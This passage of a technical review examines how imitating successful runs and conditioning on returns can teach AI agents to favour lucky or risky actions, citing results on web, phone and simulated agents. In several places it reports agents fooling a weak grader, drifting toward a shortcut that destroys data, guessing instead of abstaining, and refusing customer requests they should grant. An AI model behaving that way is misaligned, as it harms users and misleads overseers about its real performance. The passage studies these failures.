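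Eysenbach and colleagues note that averaging across goals helps when the goals call for similar actions, because using more data gives steadier estimates. It changes nothing when the agent visits different situations for different goals, and it does harm when goals share situations but need different actions. They consider this harm more likely with varied tasks, varied starting points and random dynamics. Neither a larger network nor more data fixes it. They propose a modified method that restores guaranteed improvement under some assumptions.

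None of this is gambling. The actions in the two-goal example don't differ in risk, and in each round the agent loses part of what it had learned about which action suits which goal. A language model agent might have a similar problem if developers relabelled its failed attempts at one request as good answers to another.

In 2025, Štrupl and colleagues examined why such methods often work despite the counterexample. Many practical environments are nearly deterministic, and they gave explicit limits on how far the final policy can fall short as noise increases. Besides the random actions mentioned earlier, which resemble what the online version of the Decision Transformer does, it is enough that either the starting situations already cover everything that matters or each relevant situation has only one best action.

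From the second round on, a tiny change in the environment can cause a large change in the policy. This happens even in nearly deterministic environments, though there the success rate hardly changes. The instability arises where some transitions have a probability of exactly zero. One explanation is that training divides by the chance of reaching the commanded goal. When that chance is nearly zero, a very small amount of noise can determine which action seems to have caused the success.

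The analysis assumes finite environments, unlimited data and perfect fitting. Its worked examples are a pair of slot machines, a random walk over three positions and a three-by-three grid, all much simpler than the environment of an agent that browses the web.

### ESPER groups runs by what the agent did

ESPER, the remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, puts Theorem 2.1 into practice by requesting the average return of similar runs. The difficulty is deciding which runs are similar without letting luck into the decision. ESPER trains several networks to do it:

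1. **Clustering.** One network reads a run and assigns it a label. A second network uses the label to predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to predict the next situation. Training adjusts the labels to help with predicting actions but to hurt the prediction of situations.
2. **Averaging.** Another network learns the average return of the runs that share a label. In practice it also sees the first situation and action.
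3. **Conditioning.** The policy learns to predict each action from the situation and this average, and developers then request a high average.

The two aims in the first step hold each other in check. If the label only had to be useless for predicting the environment, every run could get the same one. If it only had to help predict actions, it could carry information about luck as well, since an agent's later actions often reveal what happened to it. The clustering loss combines them as

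−β_act × log P(action | situation, label) + β_adv × log P(next situation | history, action, label)

where the two β values set the balance. In the shortcut example, runs that took the shortcut should share a label whether or not it held. Their average return is 0.145, so nobody can mistake a lucky 1 for what the shortcut usually earns.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates a value function and deliberately keeps its estimates low where the data offer little support. They used the one-step gambling game, Connect Four and a shortened version of the tile puzzle 2048. The best possible average is 1 in each, and the scores are averages over three random seeds:

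| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text reports a score of at most 0.2 for return conditioning in Connect Four, far below the 0.80 in the main comparison but close to the 0.24 scored with a simpler network. ESPER scored 0.99 with either network.

In this version of Connect Four, an agent can try to win by skill or by luck. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. The agent moves first and can force a win with careful play, or it can gamble by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column. Half the training games come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always gambles. If the careful player always wins and the gamble works 20 per cent of the time, a sixth of the won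 games used the gamble. An agent that copies the mixture of play in the won games would average about 0.73, not far from the Decision Transformer's score.

Yet the same calculation gives the training games an average of only 0.2. Asking for a win cuts the trick's share from a half to a sixth, a large improvement that Russo's theorem predicts for a yes-or-no outcome. The reward in 2048 is also yes-or-no, with 1 for building a tile worth 128 and 0 otherwise. The Decision Transformer doesn't reach the best policy in these two tasks, but it doesn't learn to gamble. Only the small game has the range of returns that can make an agent prefer a worse bet.

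In the game 2048, more data helped ESPER but not the Decision Transformer, which did no better with 5 million steps than with 250,000. ESPER's results also matched the requested average more closely. The researchers could make it win anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent of its games by changing that average. In the gambling game, they trained several versions with different settings, and those whose labels contained more information about chance events scored worse, which is consistent with the theorem.

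On deterministic movement tasks, where a run's own return is already reliable, ESPER mostly performed about as well as the Decision Transformer. Using ESPER therefore seems to reduce performance only a little when there is no luck to remove.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and the clustering may fail without one. Building such a model is manageable for a board game but much harder when the next situation is an entire web page or a customer's reply. ESPER trains networks against each other, which is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and the researchers tuned these settings separately for each environment. Different clusterings of the same data can also give different final scores.

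Yang and colleagues add two objections. The first is that the constraint covers random situations but not random rewards. The damage should be limited, because ESPER's clustering network takes only situations and actions as input, according to its published pseudocode. The second is that the policy is given only an average return, so it cannot distinguish between two behaviours that earn the same average. If passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right have equal averages, a policy given that average as its target may blend them.

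### Dichotomy of Control hides luck from the policy

Dichotomy of Control, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, avoids that second problem by giving the policy a richer description of the run than a single number. The description is a *latent variable*, a set of numbers that a network learns to extract from the run's future. The policy learns to predict actions with its help. Left alone, the description would include everything that predicts the actions, good luck among it. The method therefore requires that, at every step,

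MI(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and MI(next situation; z | history, action) = 0

Here z is the latent variable and MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another. The latent variable is allowed to contain information about what the agent will do, but not about how the environment will respond.

Training can only approximate this. A second network receives z and learns to distinguish the reward and situation that actually followed from substitutes drawn at random from the data. If z contains information about luck, this network can distinguish them more accurately, and training changes z to remove that advantage.

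Older methods put a general limit on how much z could reveal about the future. Yang and colleagues argue that no setting of this limit works well, because a strict limit also removes information about the agent's own behaviour, while a loose one still lets z carry information about luck. They make the same criticism of the remedy proposed by Villaflor and colleagues, which conditions the policy on a learned code for different possible futures.

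The trained agent needs a value of z to act on, and two further networks are used to choose it. One proposes values that are plausible from the starting situation, and the other estimates the average return of runs with each value. The system samples many values, picks the one with the highest estimated average, and uses it for the whole run. In the paper's opening example, one action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a return of 100 and otherwise returns nothing, while another always returns 10. An agent conditioned on a return of 100 takes the first action and averages 1. Dichotomy of Control takes the second because its average is higher.

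Yang and colleagues prove that the estimated average for any z equals the average the agent will actually earn, provided the constraints hold exactly, the networks make no errors, and the rewards and transitions in the data match those of the environment. Unlike Theorem 2.1, this guarantee also holds for policies without memory in environments where the current situation contains everything relevant, because it concerns only the average, not the outcome of every run.

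They tested the method in three settings:

- *Two slot machines.* The better machine was rare in the data, as in the example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that left an agent choosing each action half the time. From 1,000 samples, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result at every level of difficulty, while return conditioning and filtering for wins remained indifferent between the machines.
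- *FrozenLake.* The agent crosses a slippery grid and sometimes slides sideways. The researchers collected 100 runs from a trained agent and replaced some of its actions with random ones. With 30 per cent random actions, all methods did about equally well. With 50 per cent, Dichotomy of Control moved ahead. With 70 per cent, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than copying all the data, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable behaviour.
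- *Simulated robots.* With noise added to standard movement and maze tasks, the method generally beat the Decision Transformer, and its advantage was clearer on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

The FrozenLake results suggest that correcting for luck is most worthwhile when the data are poor. If most runs come from a good agent, copying them is safe even when some succeeded by luck.

The method needs several extra networks and another setting to tune. It is also poor at stitching, which means combining the good first half of one run with the good second half of another. Because z describes the behaviour of a whole run, the agent can more easily choose among behaviours in the data than assemble a better one.

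### Critics replace one result with an average

A more direct correction uses a *critic*, a network that learns a value function. Developers train the critic on all runs to estimate the average return after each action. They then label each action in the data with this estimate instead of the return that happened to follow, train the policy on the new labels, and request the highest value available in the current situation. Schmidhuber made a similar suggestion early on, which was to train upside-down agents on expected rewards.

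The critic labels the shortcut 0.145 every time the agent takes it. If the shortcut then breaks, the estimate falls to 0.01 for pushing on and 0.09 for turning back. The agent's request has to fall from 0.145 as well, because no action available after the break has an estimate that high.

Critics can also be used without requests, to set how strongly the agent imitates each action. Russo describes a large family of methods that weight actions by an exponential of the critic's estimate. In the earlier example, weighting runs by an exponential of their returns led an agent to prefer a one-in-ten chance of 40 points to a sure 5. If the critic averages the returns first, the risky action is worth 0.4 and the safe one 0.5, measured in tens of points. Their weights are then e^0.4 = 1.49 and e^0.5 = 1.65, so the agent prefers the safe action. Thresholds and rankings also become risk-neutral, at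 least in which action they prefer, if they compare estimated averages instead of single results. DigiRL, covered in the next section, uses an estimate of this kind to select steps for an agent that operates a phone.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and picking the highest estimate brings back some selection for luck. With ten recorded attempts at the risky action, there is a 26 per cent chance that two or more won, which would raise its recorded average above 5. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of such an error is below 1 per cent. The same problem affects ESPER's group averages and the values that Dichotomy of Control assigns to z. More data can fix this error, but it does not stop an agent that asks for 40 points from gambling.

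Adding a critic also loses the simplicity that made imitation attractive. The critic is another network to train, and it can be badly wrong about actions that are rare in the data. A value function doesn't guarantee a better agent either. In Connect Four, CQL, which learns one, scored 0.61, below the Decision Transformer's 0.80.

All these corrections need the failed runs. The guarantee for Dichotomy of Control assumes that the data represent the environment accurately, and keeping only successful runs breaks that assumption. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the kept runs contain 80 traces and 10 guesses, all successful. A critic trained on them would give tracing and guessing the same average of 1, and so would ESPER. Asking for the highest average would then return the same eight-to-one mixture as plain imitation. Developers who may want to correct for luck later should store the failures,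 even if they first train only on the successes.

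## Experiments with tool-using language model agents

Researchers tested ESPER and Dichotomy of Control on board games, grids and simulated robots, where they knew or controlled the odds. Chance also affects the results of a language model agent that browses the web or operates a phone, but its developers seldom know the odds.

### Where chance enters

Writing text is deterministic, as Russo points out, in that each token the model picks leads to only one possible next situation. The model usually picks tokens at random from its predicted probabilities, but this randomness is part of the policy.

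*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats each tool result as a random draw from a distribution. The agent doesn't know this distribution, which depends on the history and the latest action. It is trivial for a calculator, which always returns the same result for the same calculation, but a live website can return many different results for the same click.

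Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, trained agents to operate Android phones, and Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained agents on live websites. Their accounts, together with tests of customer service agents, give six main ways in which two identical attempts can come out differently:

- Websites and apps change their layout or content.
- Pop-up adverts and login requests interrupt the agent.
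- Search engines return results in a different order.
- Pages fail to load, or a site decides that the visitor is a bot and blocks it.
- Simulated users, usually played by another language model, phrase their replies differently.
- The grader makes a mistake.

Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed runs of their finished agent and traced 51 of them to blocked access or other trouble in the environment. Another 27 came from poor reasoning or forgotten conditions, 13 from misreading or misclicking on pages, and 9 from a faulty task or grade. On one benchmark, the same agent completed 67 per cent of tasks in a single attempt and over 90 per cent in at least one of four attempts. The agent's random choices and the websites both contribute to that difference, but the scores don't show how much each contributes.

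Websites also change over time. Bai and colleagues trained a phone agent on runs from 1 to 3 June and tested it from 7 to 11 June. Its success rate gradually fell, while a copy that kept training on new runs held steady. Even a run that succeeded through good decisions may therefore be a poor example a week later.

Much of this noise has no effect on what an agent learns from a success filter. Suppose a site blocks one visit in five, whatever the agent does. Every action's chance of success falls by a fifth, and so does the average chance, so the ratio Q/V in the filter's formula stays the same. The agent loses a fifth of its training examples but would learn the same policy from unlimited data. If some actions are blocked more often than others, they also appear less often among the successes, and a yes-or-no filter accounts for that correctly.

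### Grading errors

Wrong grades need more care. Suppose the grader passes a failed run with probability f and rejects a good run with probability m. An action that truly succeeds with probability p then earns a success label with probability

f + (1 − f − m) × p

If the error rates f and m are the same for every action and add up to less than 1, better actions still get labels more often, but the agent learns to favour them more slowly. With both error rates at 10 per cent, an action that works 60 per cent of the time gets a label 58 per cent of the time, and one that works 20 per cent of the time gets a label 26 per cent of the time. The ratio between the two rates falls from 3 to about 2.2.

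The filter can favour a worse method if that method's failures look more like successes. Suppose an agent can book a table by a careful method that works 60 per cent of the time or a quick one that works 40 per cent of the time. When the careful method fails, the site shows an error message, and the grader passes only 5 per cent of these failures. When the quick method fails, it leaves a page that looks like a confirmation, and the grader passes half of them. If the grader also passes every real booking, it labels the careful method successful 62 per cent of the time and the quick one 70 per cent. Repeated filtering would settle on the quick method because, as with a badly chosen score threshold, the label doesn't measure what the developers want.

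False passes do the most damage on hard tasks. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed and the grader also passes 5 per cent of the failures, almost half of the kept runs are failures.

Estimates of graders' accuracy vary widely. Bai and colleagues' grader, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, disagreed with human judges about 2.8 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter grader to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts, and it matched them on 89.8 per cent of 500 new runs. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs by other web agents, only 72.8 per cent of the runs it passed were real successes. Yang and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because those runs lacked the feedback messages that their grader relies on. Even so, if the grader had been used to filter those runs for training, more than a quarter of the training set would have been failures.

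Another experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model as the grader without training it to grade. The agent's training rewards rose higher than with the other graders, but its success rate in evaluation was much lower. That agent learned by GRPO, so learning from failed runs as well as successful ones did not stop it from fooling the grader.

### Phone agents

DigiRL (2024) is still one of the more detailed comparisons with filtered cloning, though its model had only 1.3 billion parameters. The agent sees the last two screenshots and can tap, swipe and type. Its tasks include finding a restaurant's menu and searching an online shop for a product. The reward is 1 if the grader accepts the result and 0 otherwise. Bai and colleagues started both methods from the same model and gave them similar amounts of data, either about 1,500 stored runs or about 500 stored runs followed by 1,000 new ones.

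| Training | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on human demonstrations | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Filtered cloning, stored runs only | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| DigiRL, stored runs only | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered cloning, stored and new runs | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL, stored and new runs | 71.9% | 67.2% |

With new runs, DigiRL scored 10.4 points higher than filtered cloning on general tasks and 9.4 points higher on web shopping. Filtered cloning still achieved about four fifths of DigiRL's improvement over the starting model. The tests covered 96 tasks in each category, and each result with new runs is the average of only two training runs.

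DigiRL is itself a form of filtered imitation, but it filters twice. The first filter compares a run's result with the predicted success rate for its task and prefers successes on hard tasks. The second selects single steps. At step h of a run that may last H steps, it computes

A = w × r + (1 − w × r) × (V(next screen) − V(current screen)), where w = λ^(H − h)

Here r is the run's final result, 1 or 0, V is a learned estimate of the chance of success from a screen, and λ sets how quickly the final result loses influence over earlier steps. DigiRL trains on a step if A is greater than 1/H. Early in a run w is close to zero, so to be selected a step has to raise the estimated chance of success, whatever happens later, while near the end the final result counts for more.

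This estimate removes most of the luck that follows a step, but not the luck in the step itself, because it uses the screen that happened to appear next. Suppose a run may last ten steps, so the filter keeps a step only if A exceeds 0.1. At an early screen, a reliable action always leads to a screen with a 55 per cent chance of success. A risky action leads to a 90 per cent screen three times in ten and to a 20 per cent screen otherwise, for an average of 41 per cent. If the agent takes each action half the time, the current screen is worth 0.48. The reliable action gains only 0.07, so the filter never keeps it. The risky action gains 0.42 when it works, so the filter keeps it three times in ten. An agent trained on these steps would always gamble, whereas a simpler filter on whole runs would favour the reliable action by 55 to 41.

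Bai and colleagues credit the step filter with a 12 per cent gain in efficiency on the shopping tasks and the preference for hard tasks with about 25 per cent faster learning, so the larger contribution had nothing to do with luck. In the experiments on stored runs, DigiRL left out the preference for hard tasks and used all the successful runs, so the step filter should be the main difference from plain cloning. The filter added 12 points on general tasks and nothing on web shopping.

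A critic that scores actions instead of screens can avoid the problem in the ten-step example, because it averages over the screens that might follow. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains such a critic for phone control using only stored runs. For each recorded screen, the policy proposes several actions, the critic ranks them, and the policy learns to imitate the best. This is a best-of-n rule, but it ranks actions by their estimated average result, so one lucky result has little influence if the critic is accurate. In the ten-step example, an accurate critic would score the reliable action at 0.55 and the risky one at 0.41. Digi-Q beat the best earlier method for learning from stored runs by a relative 21.2 per cent. It also fine-tunes the model to notice which actions change the screen, so this gain doesn't measure the value of averaging out luck alone.

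### Live websites and simulated worlds

The clearest failure of filtered cloning comes from OpenWebRL. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 412 successful runs by a much larger model, then trained it further on about 2,200 live-website tasks with their version of GRPO, using 48 tasks per round and five attempts at each. For comparison, they trained the same starting model by filtered cloning, in which it imitated only its own successful runs. Two earlier live-website projects, PAE and WebGym, had used this method.

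Filtered cloning initially earned competitive rewards on the training tasks. Its success rate in evaluation then fell steadily and ended below 30 per cent, while GRPO's passed 50 per cent. Both figures exclude attempts cut short by blocked pages or lost connections.

The fall is surprising because exact success conditioning on fresh runs can't lower the success rate on the tasks it trains on. Some departure from those conditions must have caused it. Fitting errors may have built up over many rounds, wrong grades may have let failures in, or the model may have become too specialised to handle the evaluation tasks. Other results from Yang and colleagues make the last explanation plausible. GRPO produced a worse model when it started from one that had imitated 1,900 of the teacher's runs rather than 412, although the larger set was also less carefully chosen. Imitation can apparently leave a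 model less able to improve, even when the examples come from a strong teacher.

Unlike filtered cloning, GRPO also selected tasks by their results. It discarded every task on which all five attempts succeeded or all five failed, and drew more tasks until it had 48 with mixed results. When Yang and colleagues removed this rule, GRPO's training also became less stable, so part of the gap may come from task selection.

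Yu and colleagues compared rejection sampling fine-tuning with GRPO in three simulated worlds. ALFWorld contains household chores, WebShop is an online shop, and ScienceWorld sets elementary science experiments. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model throughout:

| Success rate | Untrained | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 34.0% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| WebShop | 2.5% | 16.0% | 64.5% |
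| ScienceWorld | 2.5% | 4.5% | 64.5% |

These worlds have no pop-up adverts, blocked pages or redesigned websites, yet two of the three gaps are far larger than those on phones. Chance in the environment is therefore unlikely to be the main reason filtered cloning falls behind. The number of successes available to imitate looks more important. Filtering did worst in the two worlds where the untrained model succeeded only one time in 40. A different agent that started from about 1,500 successful demonstrations reached 61.5 per cent in ScienceWorld with the same kind of filter. On Sokoban and Search-R1, as described earlier, imitating the best runs in each batch roughly matched GRPO.

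Yu and colleagues also added imitation of successful runs to GRPO, which lowered its success rate in ScienceWorld from 64.5 to 57.0 per cent. They attribute the drop to detours, invalid or pointless actions that the agent later made up for. A successful run may contain detours, and the filter keeps them. Their own method, CoPE, also adds an exercise on successful runs to GRPO, but the model predicts its next few actions and not just the current one. These predictions often include the recovery from a detour. CoPE raised the success rate to 72.5 per cent. In both cases GRPO trained the model on failures as well as successes, so the gap between 57.0 and 72.5 per cent comes from what the model learned about the successes in the added exercise.

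### Easy tasks crowd out hard ones

When an agent trains on a pool of tasks, keeping only successful runs affects which tasks it learns from as well as which actions it imitates. If it attempts each task equally often, a task it completes 80 per cent of the time supplies 16 times as many kept runs as one it completes 5 per cent of the time.

In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this in WebShop. GPT-4 completed only about 35 per cent of the training tasks, so an 8-billion-parameter model that imitated its successes started with no examples of how to solve the other 65 per cent. After further rounds of filtered training on its own runs, the small model had still not solved about half of these tasks.

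The small model had not learned to look beyond the first page of search results. If every shirt on that page was too expensive, it bought one anyway. A simpler explanation than reckless gambling is that on easy tasks the first page usually contains something suitable, so the kept runs seldom showed what to do when it didn't. GPT-4 tried the "Next" button on 16.8 per cent of tasks, but it often failed later for other reasons, and the filter then removed the whole run.

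Lan and colleagues recover some of these lost examples by restarting the small model from points along GPT-4's failed runs. If the small model succeeds from one of those points, GPT-4's actions up to there were probably useful, and the method adds them to the training set. This raised the success rate in WebShop from 53.6 to 58.4 per cent, and to 62.0 per cent when they also used runs from the weaker GPT-3.5. In ScienceWorld the rate rose from 62.5 to 68.5 per cent. The method needs an environment that can return to any earlier point, which a live website can't do. In a stochastic environment, a single successful restart would also be weak evidence, because it might be luck.

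In WebShop, a model that imitated only GPT-4's successful runs reached 46.4 per cent, while one that imitated all of GPT-4's runs reached 37.2 per cent. These results don't suggest that developers should simply keep every run.

If the policy can tell tasks apart, the only harm from an excess of easy tasks is wasted data. The success-conditioning formula applies in each situation separately, so 1,000 kept runs of an easy task don't change what the ideal policy does on a hard one. The hard task still has too few examples, or none, so the agent improves on it slowly or not at all. Developers can reduce the waste by limiting the runs per task. For their 412 demonstrations, Yang and colleagues kept one successful run for each task and capped the number of tasks per website. They always chose the shortest successful run, which probably favours runs where nothing went wrong and leaves out examples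 of recovery.

The policy becomes distorted when the model treats different tasks as if they were the same. It then learns a blend of their actions, and the easy task dominates the blend. Yu and colleagues suspect that this happened to CoPE on τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents. In its airline section, 38 per cent of tasks require the agent to leave the database unchanged, usually by refusing a request. Early in training the agent succeeded on 52 per cent of these tasks, but on only 8.9 per cent of those that required a change. If it attempted all tasks equally often, refusal tasks supplied about 78 per cent of its successes:

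0.38 × 0.52 / (0.38 × 0.52 + 0.62 × 0.089) ≈ 0.78

The two kinds of task can look almost identical. For example, when a customer asks to cancel a booking, the agent should refuse only if the customer also demands a refund above 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues argue that the model also began refusing requests it should have granted. In their account, it then succeeded at those tasks even less often, so refusals made up a larger share of the next round of examples. CoPE scored 16.2 per cent on the airline tasks, compared with 26.2 per cent for GRPO alone. In the retail section, where only 4.4 per cent of tasks leave the database unchanged, CoPE raised the score from 17.5 to 29.4 per cent.

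The explanation is plausible but seems incomplete. If the test tasks have the same mix as the training tasks, an agent that refused everything would score about 38 per cent, well above both methods. CoPE's score of 16.2 per cent means that it also failed most of the tasks that called for a refusal. If the two kinds of request were indistinguishable, refusing more often would be the right response, since the type of request would be one more source of chance, which Russo's guarantee would cover. The harm arises because the requests differ in details that the model failed to use.

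The supposed error is also excessive caution, the opposite of gambling. Keeping only successful runs across tasks favours whichever action solves the easy tasks. That action may be refusing a request in an airline's customer service, or buying the first plausible product in an online shop.

### What these comparisons can show

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of how a method treats luck. GRPO, unlike filtered cloning, uses failed runs, but the systems also differ in which tasks they favour. DigiRL prioritises successes on hard tasks, and OpenWebRL drops tasks with uniform results. Both rules counteract the excess of easy tasks, and the filtered-cloning versions used neither.

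GRPO also corrects poorly for luck within a run. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, point out that GRPO and its relatives largely credit a step according to how its run ended. Two nearly identical steps can receive opposite credit because one run went wrong later, and only averaging over many runs evens this out. Their remedy gives extra credit to steps in failed runs that resemble steps in a successful one. A small model trained this way reached a success rate of 74.8 per cent in WebShop, compared with a published 65.0 per cent for the method theirs builds on. Where chance is important, the remedy could backfire, because a losing gamble looks just like a winning one and would also earn extra credit.

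With yes-or-no rewards, theory gives little reason to expect the two methods to produce agents with different attitudes to risk. Yu and colleagues show that the earlier result for REINFORCE also holds for an idealised version of GRPO. Penalising failures pushes the policy, on average, in the same direction as imitating successes.

A success rate doesn't measure risk-taking either. When a run can only succeed or fail, risk-seeking and risk-neutral agents prefer the same actions, so their choices can't reveal a preference for risk. An agent that completes 30 per cent of its tasks may be reckless, timid or incompetent. The success rate also counts a harmless failure the same as an irreversible one.

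To detect gambling, researchers need tasks where the actions have known odds and more than two returns are possible. They also need to record what the agent chose, because a good choice can still end badly.

### Tests of risk-taking

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trained language model agents on successful runs and then measured their attitude to risk, and none that repeated such training at several levels of randomness in the environment. The closest studies each cover only half of the question.

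*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) measures how fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback change the way models weigh gains, losses and probabilities. It shows that researchers can compare a model's risk profile before and after training, but it studies general post-training, not imitation of successful agent runs. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models have recognisable risk profiles, which persist over repeated interactions and mostly hold when different models play together. It suggests that the accumulated effects of training may explain these profiles, but does not test which stage produced them.

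*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models in environments with known odds. In its version of Frozen Lake, a slippery grid, each move goes in the intended direction only one time in three. Sokoban has no such randomness. PPO, which relies on a critic, did better in Sokoban, while GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues suggest that the slipping makes the value of a position hard to estimate. If so, critics are least reliable where they are most needed to average out luck. But the two games differ in much more than their randomness, so this is only weak evidence.

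Their other stochastic task is closer to a test of gambling. The agent chooses between two slot machines with names such as Phoenix and Dragon. One always pays 0.15. The other pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, which averages 0.25. A risk-neutral agent should therefore choose the risky machine, and Wang and colleagues count that choice as success. They wanted to see whether an agent would learn to take a worthwhile risk even though the safe machine pays out more often.

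The agent trained on a choice between two machines named "Teacher" and "Engineer", where "Engineer" was the risky one. It was then tested on "Librarian" and "Trader". It chose correctly every time when "Trader" was the risky machine, but only 67.6 per cent of the time when "Librarian" was. Some of its apparent attitude to risk therefore came from associations with the words and not from experience of the payoffs.

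Wang and colleagues trained with PPO and GRPO, not with a success filter, and a game in which the risky option is better can't expose bad gambling. A small change would fix that. If the risky machine paid 1 only 10 per cent of the time, its average would be 0.10 and the safe machine would be the right choice. For an agent that starts by choosing each machine half the time, exact filtering would have these effects after one round:

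| Runs kept | Risky choices if it wins 25% of the time | Risky choices if it wins 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, weighted by reward | 62.5% | 40% |
| Any reward above 0 | 20% | 9% |
| Only a reward of 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Best of 16 | 88% | 56% |

Keeping only runs with a reward of 1 looks like the best method in the original game, because the agent then chooses the better machine every time, but in the altered game it makes the agent choose the worse machine every time. Only weighting by reward moves the agent toward the better machine in both games.

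## Failure costs that a success label leaves out

In a slot-machine game, the worst outcome is a payout of nothing, but an agent with access to files or bank accounts can leave its user worse off than if it had never started. A success label marks a run that does harm and a run that achieves nothing as the same failure, and the filter discards both, so an agent can raise its success rate while its average result gets worse.

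Suppose an agent can update a database in two ways. The careful method makes a backup first. It works 80 per cent of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. The shortcut skips the backup and works 85 per cent of the time, but in 5 per cent of attempts it destroys the data. Its other failures are harmless. If a success is worth 1 and losing the data costs as much as 20 successes, the average results are

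careful method: 0.80 × 1 = 0.80

shortcut: 0.85 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.15

The shortcut would be the better choice only if losing the data cost less than a single success. Exact filtering prefers it anyway, because it succeeds more often. For an agent that starts by using each method half the time, repeated filtering with fresh runs has these effects:

| Rounds of filtering | Uses the shortcut | Success rate | Average result |
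|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82.5% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 51.5% | 82.6% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 65% | 83.2% | 0.19 |
| 40 | 92% | 84.6% | −0.07 |
| No limit | 100% | 85% | −0.15 |

Developers who watched only the success rate would see slow, steady progress, because the agent moves towards the method that is more likely to succeed. Over the first 40 rounds, however, the share of runs that destroy data rises from 2.5 to 4.6 per cent. The agent is therefore gambling if we judge its results by what they are worth, though not if we judge them by the success label alone.

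### Why reinforcement learning makes the same mistake

Reinforcement learning on the same label would also teach the agent to take the shortcut every time. It aims for the highest success rate, which here is 85 per cent, and the agent can reach that only by always taking the shortcut. Russo's identity showed that imitation and reinforcement learning start by changing the agent in the same direction when the runs are fresh.

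Learning from failures doesn't teach an agent which ones are worse if they all carry the same score. In a GRPO group of 16 runs with 13 successes, each of the three failures scores about 2.1 standard deviations below the average, whether it stopped with an error message or wiped the database. A stricter definition of success, requiring both that the update work and that no data be lost, wouldn't help either, because the runs that lost data had already failed.

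If developers do score the damage, reinforcement learning can use the score directly by giving a destructive run a reward of −20, whereas a filter can only leave the run out. The coin labels described earlier get around this limit, but slowly. On a scale from −20 to 1, the agent needs about 47 rounds to use the careful method 90 per cent of the time.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Language models face a milder version of this choice when they don't know an answer. They can guess or abstain by saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state plausible falsehoods partly because developers score them on tests with no penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks the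 paper examines, nine grade answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent's patch either passes the tests or doesn't.

The argument applies to right-or-wrong scoring in general, whether developers use the scores to filter runs, train by reinforcement learning or choose between finished models. Filtering is the most abrupt case because an abstention never earns the success label, so one round of exact filtering removes it completely. Suppose a model abstains on 60 per cent of its attempts at a hard question and otherwise guesses, with a 5 per cent chance of being right. After one round it always guesses. Its correct answers rise from 2 to 5 per cent of attempts, and its wrong answers from 38 to 95 per cent.

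*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), tests how scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when the two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, in one case from 49 to 36 per cent. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would have rejected it. When scoring subtracted 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

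Their proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and let L be the penalty for a wrong one. If abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. With a penalty of 20, the penalty for losing the database, it should be more than 95 per cent sure. The four models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

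### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Later tests suggest that stating the penalty often has little effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one and found that models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalty. The models also reported their confidence. When the researchers applied the formula to those reports instead of letting the models decide, scores on a very hard set of questions improved for all ten models. GPT-5-mini's average at high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides out the size of the penalty. But all ten averages were still negative, because the reported confidence was too high.

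An agent that often declines tasks hasn't necessarily weighed how bad a failure would be. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. Raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 per cent then changed that rate by less than one percentage point, so the models had responded to the wording and not to the stakes.

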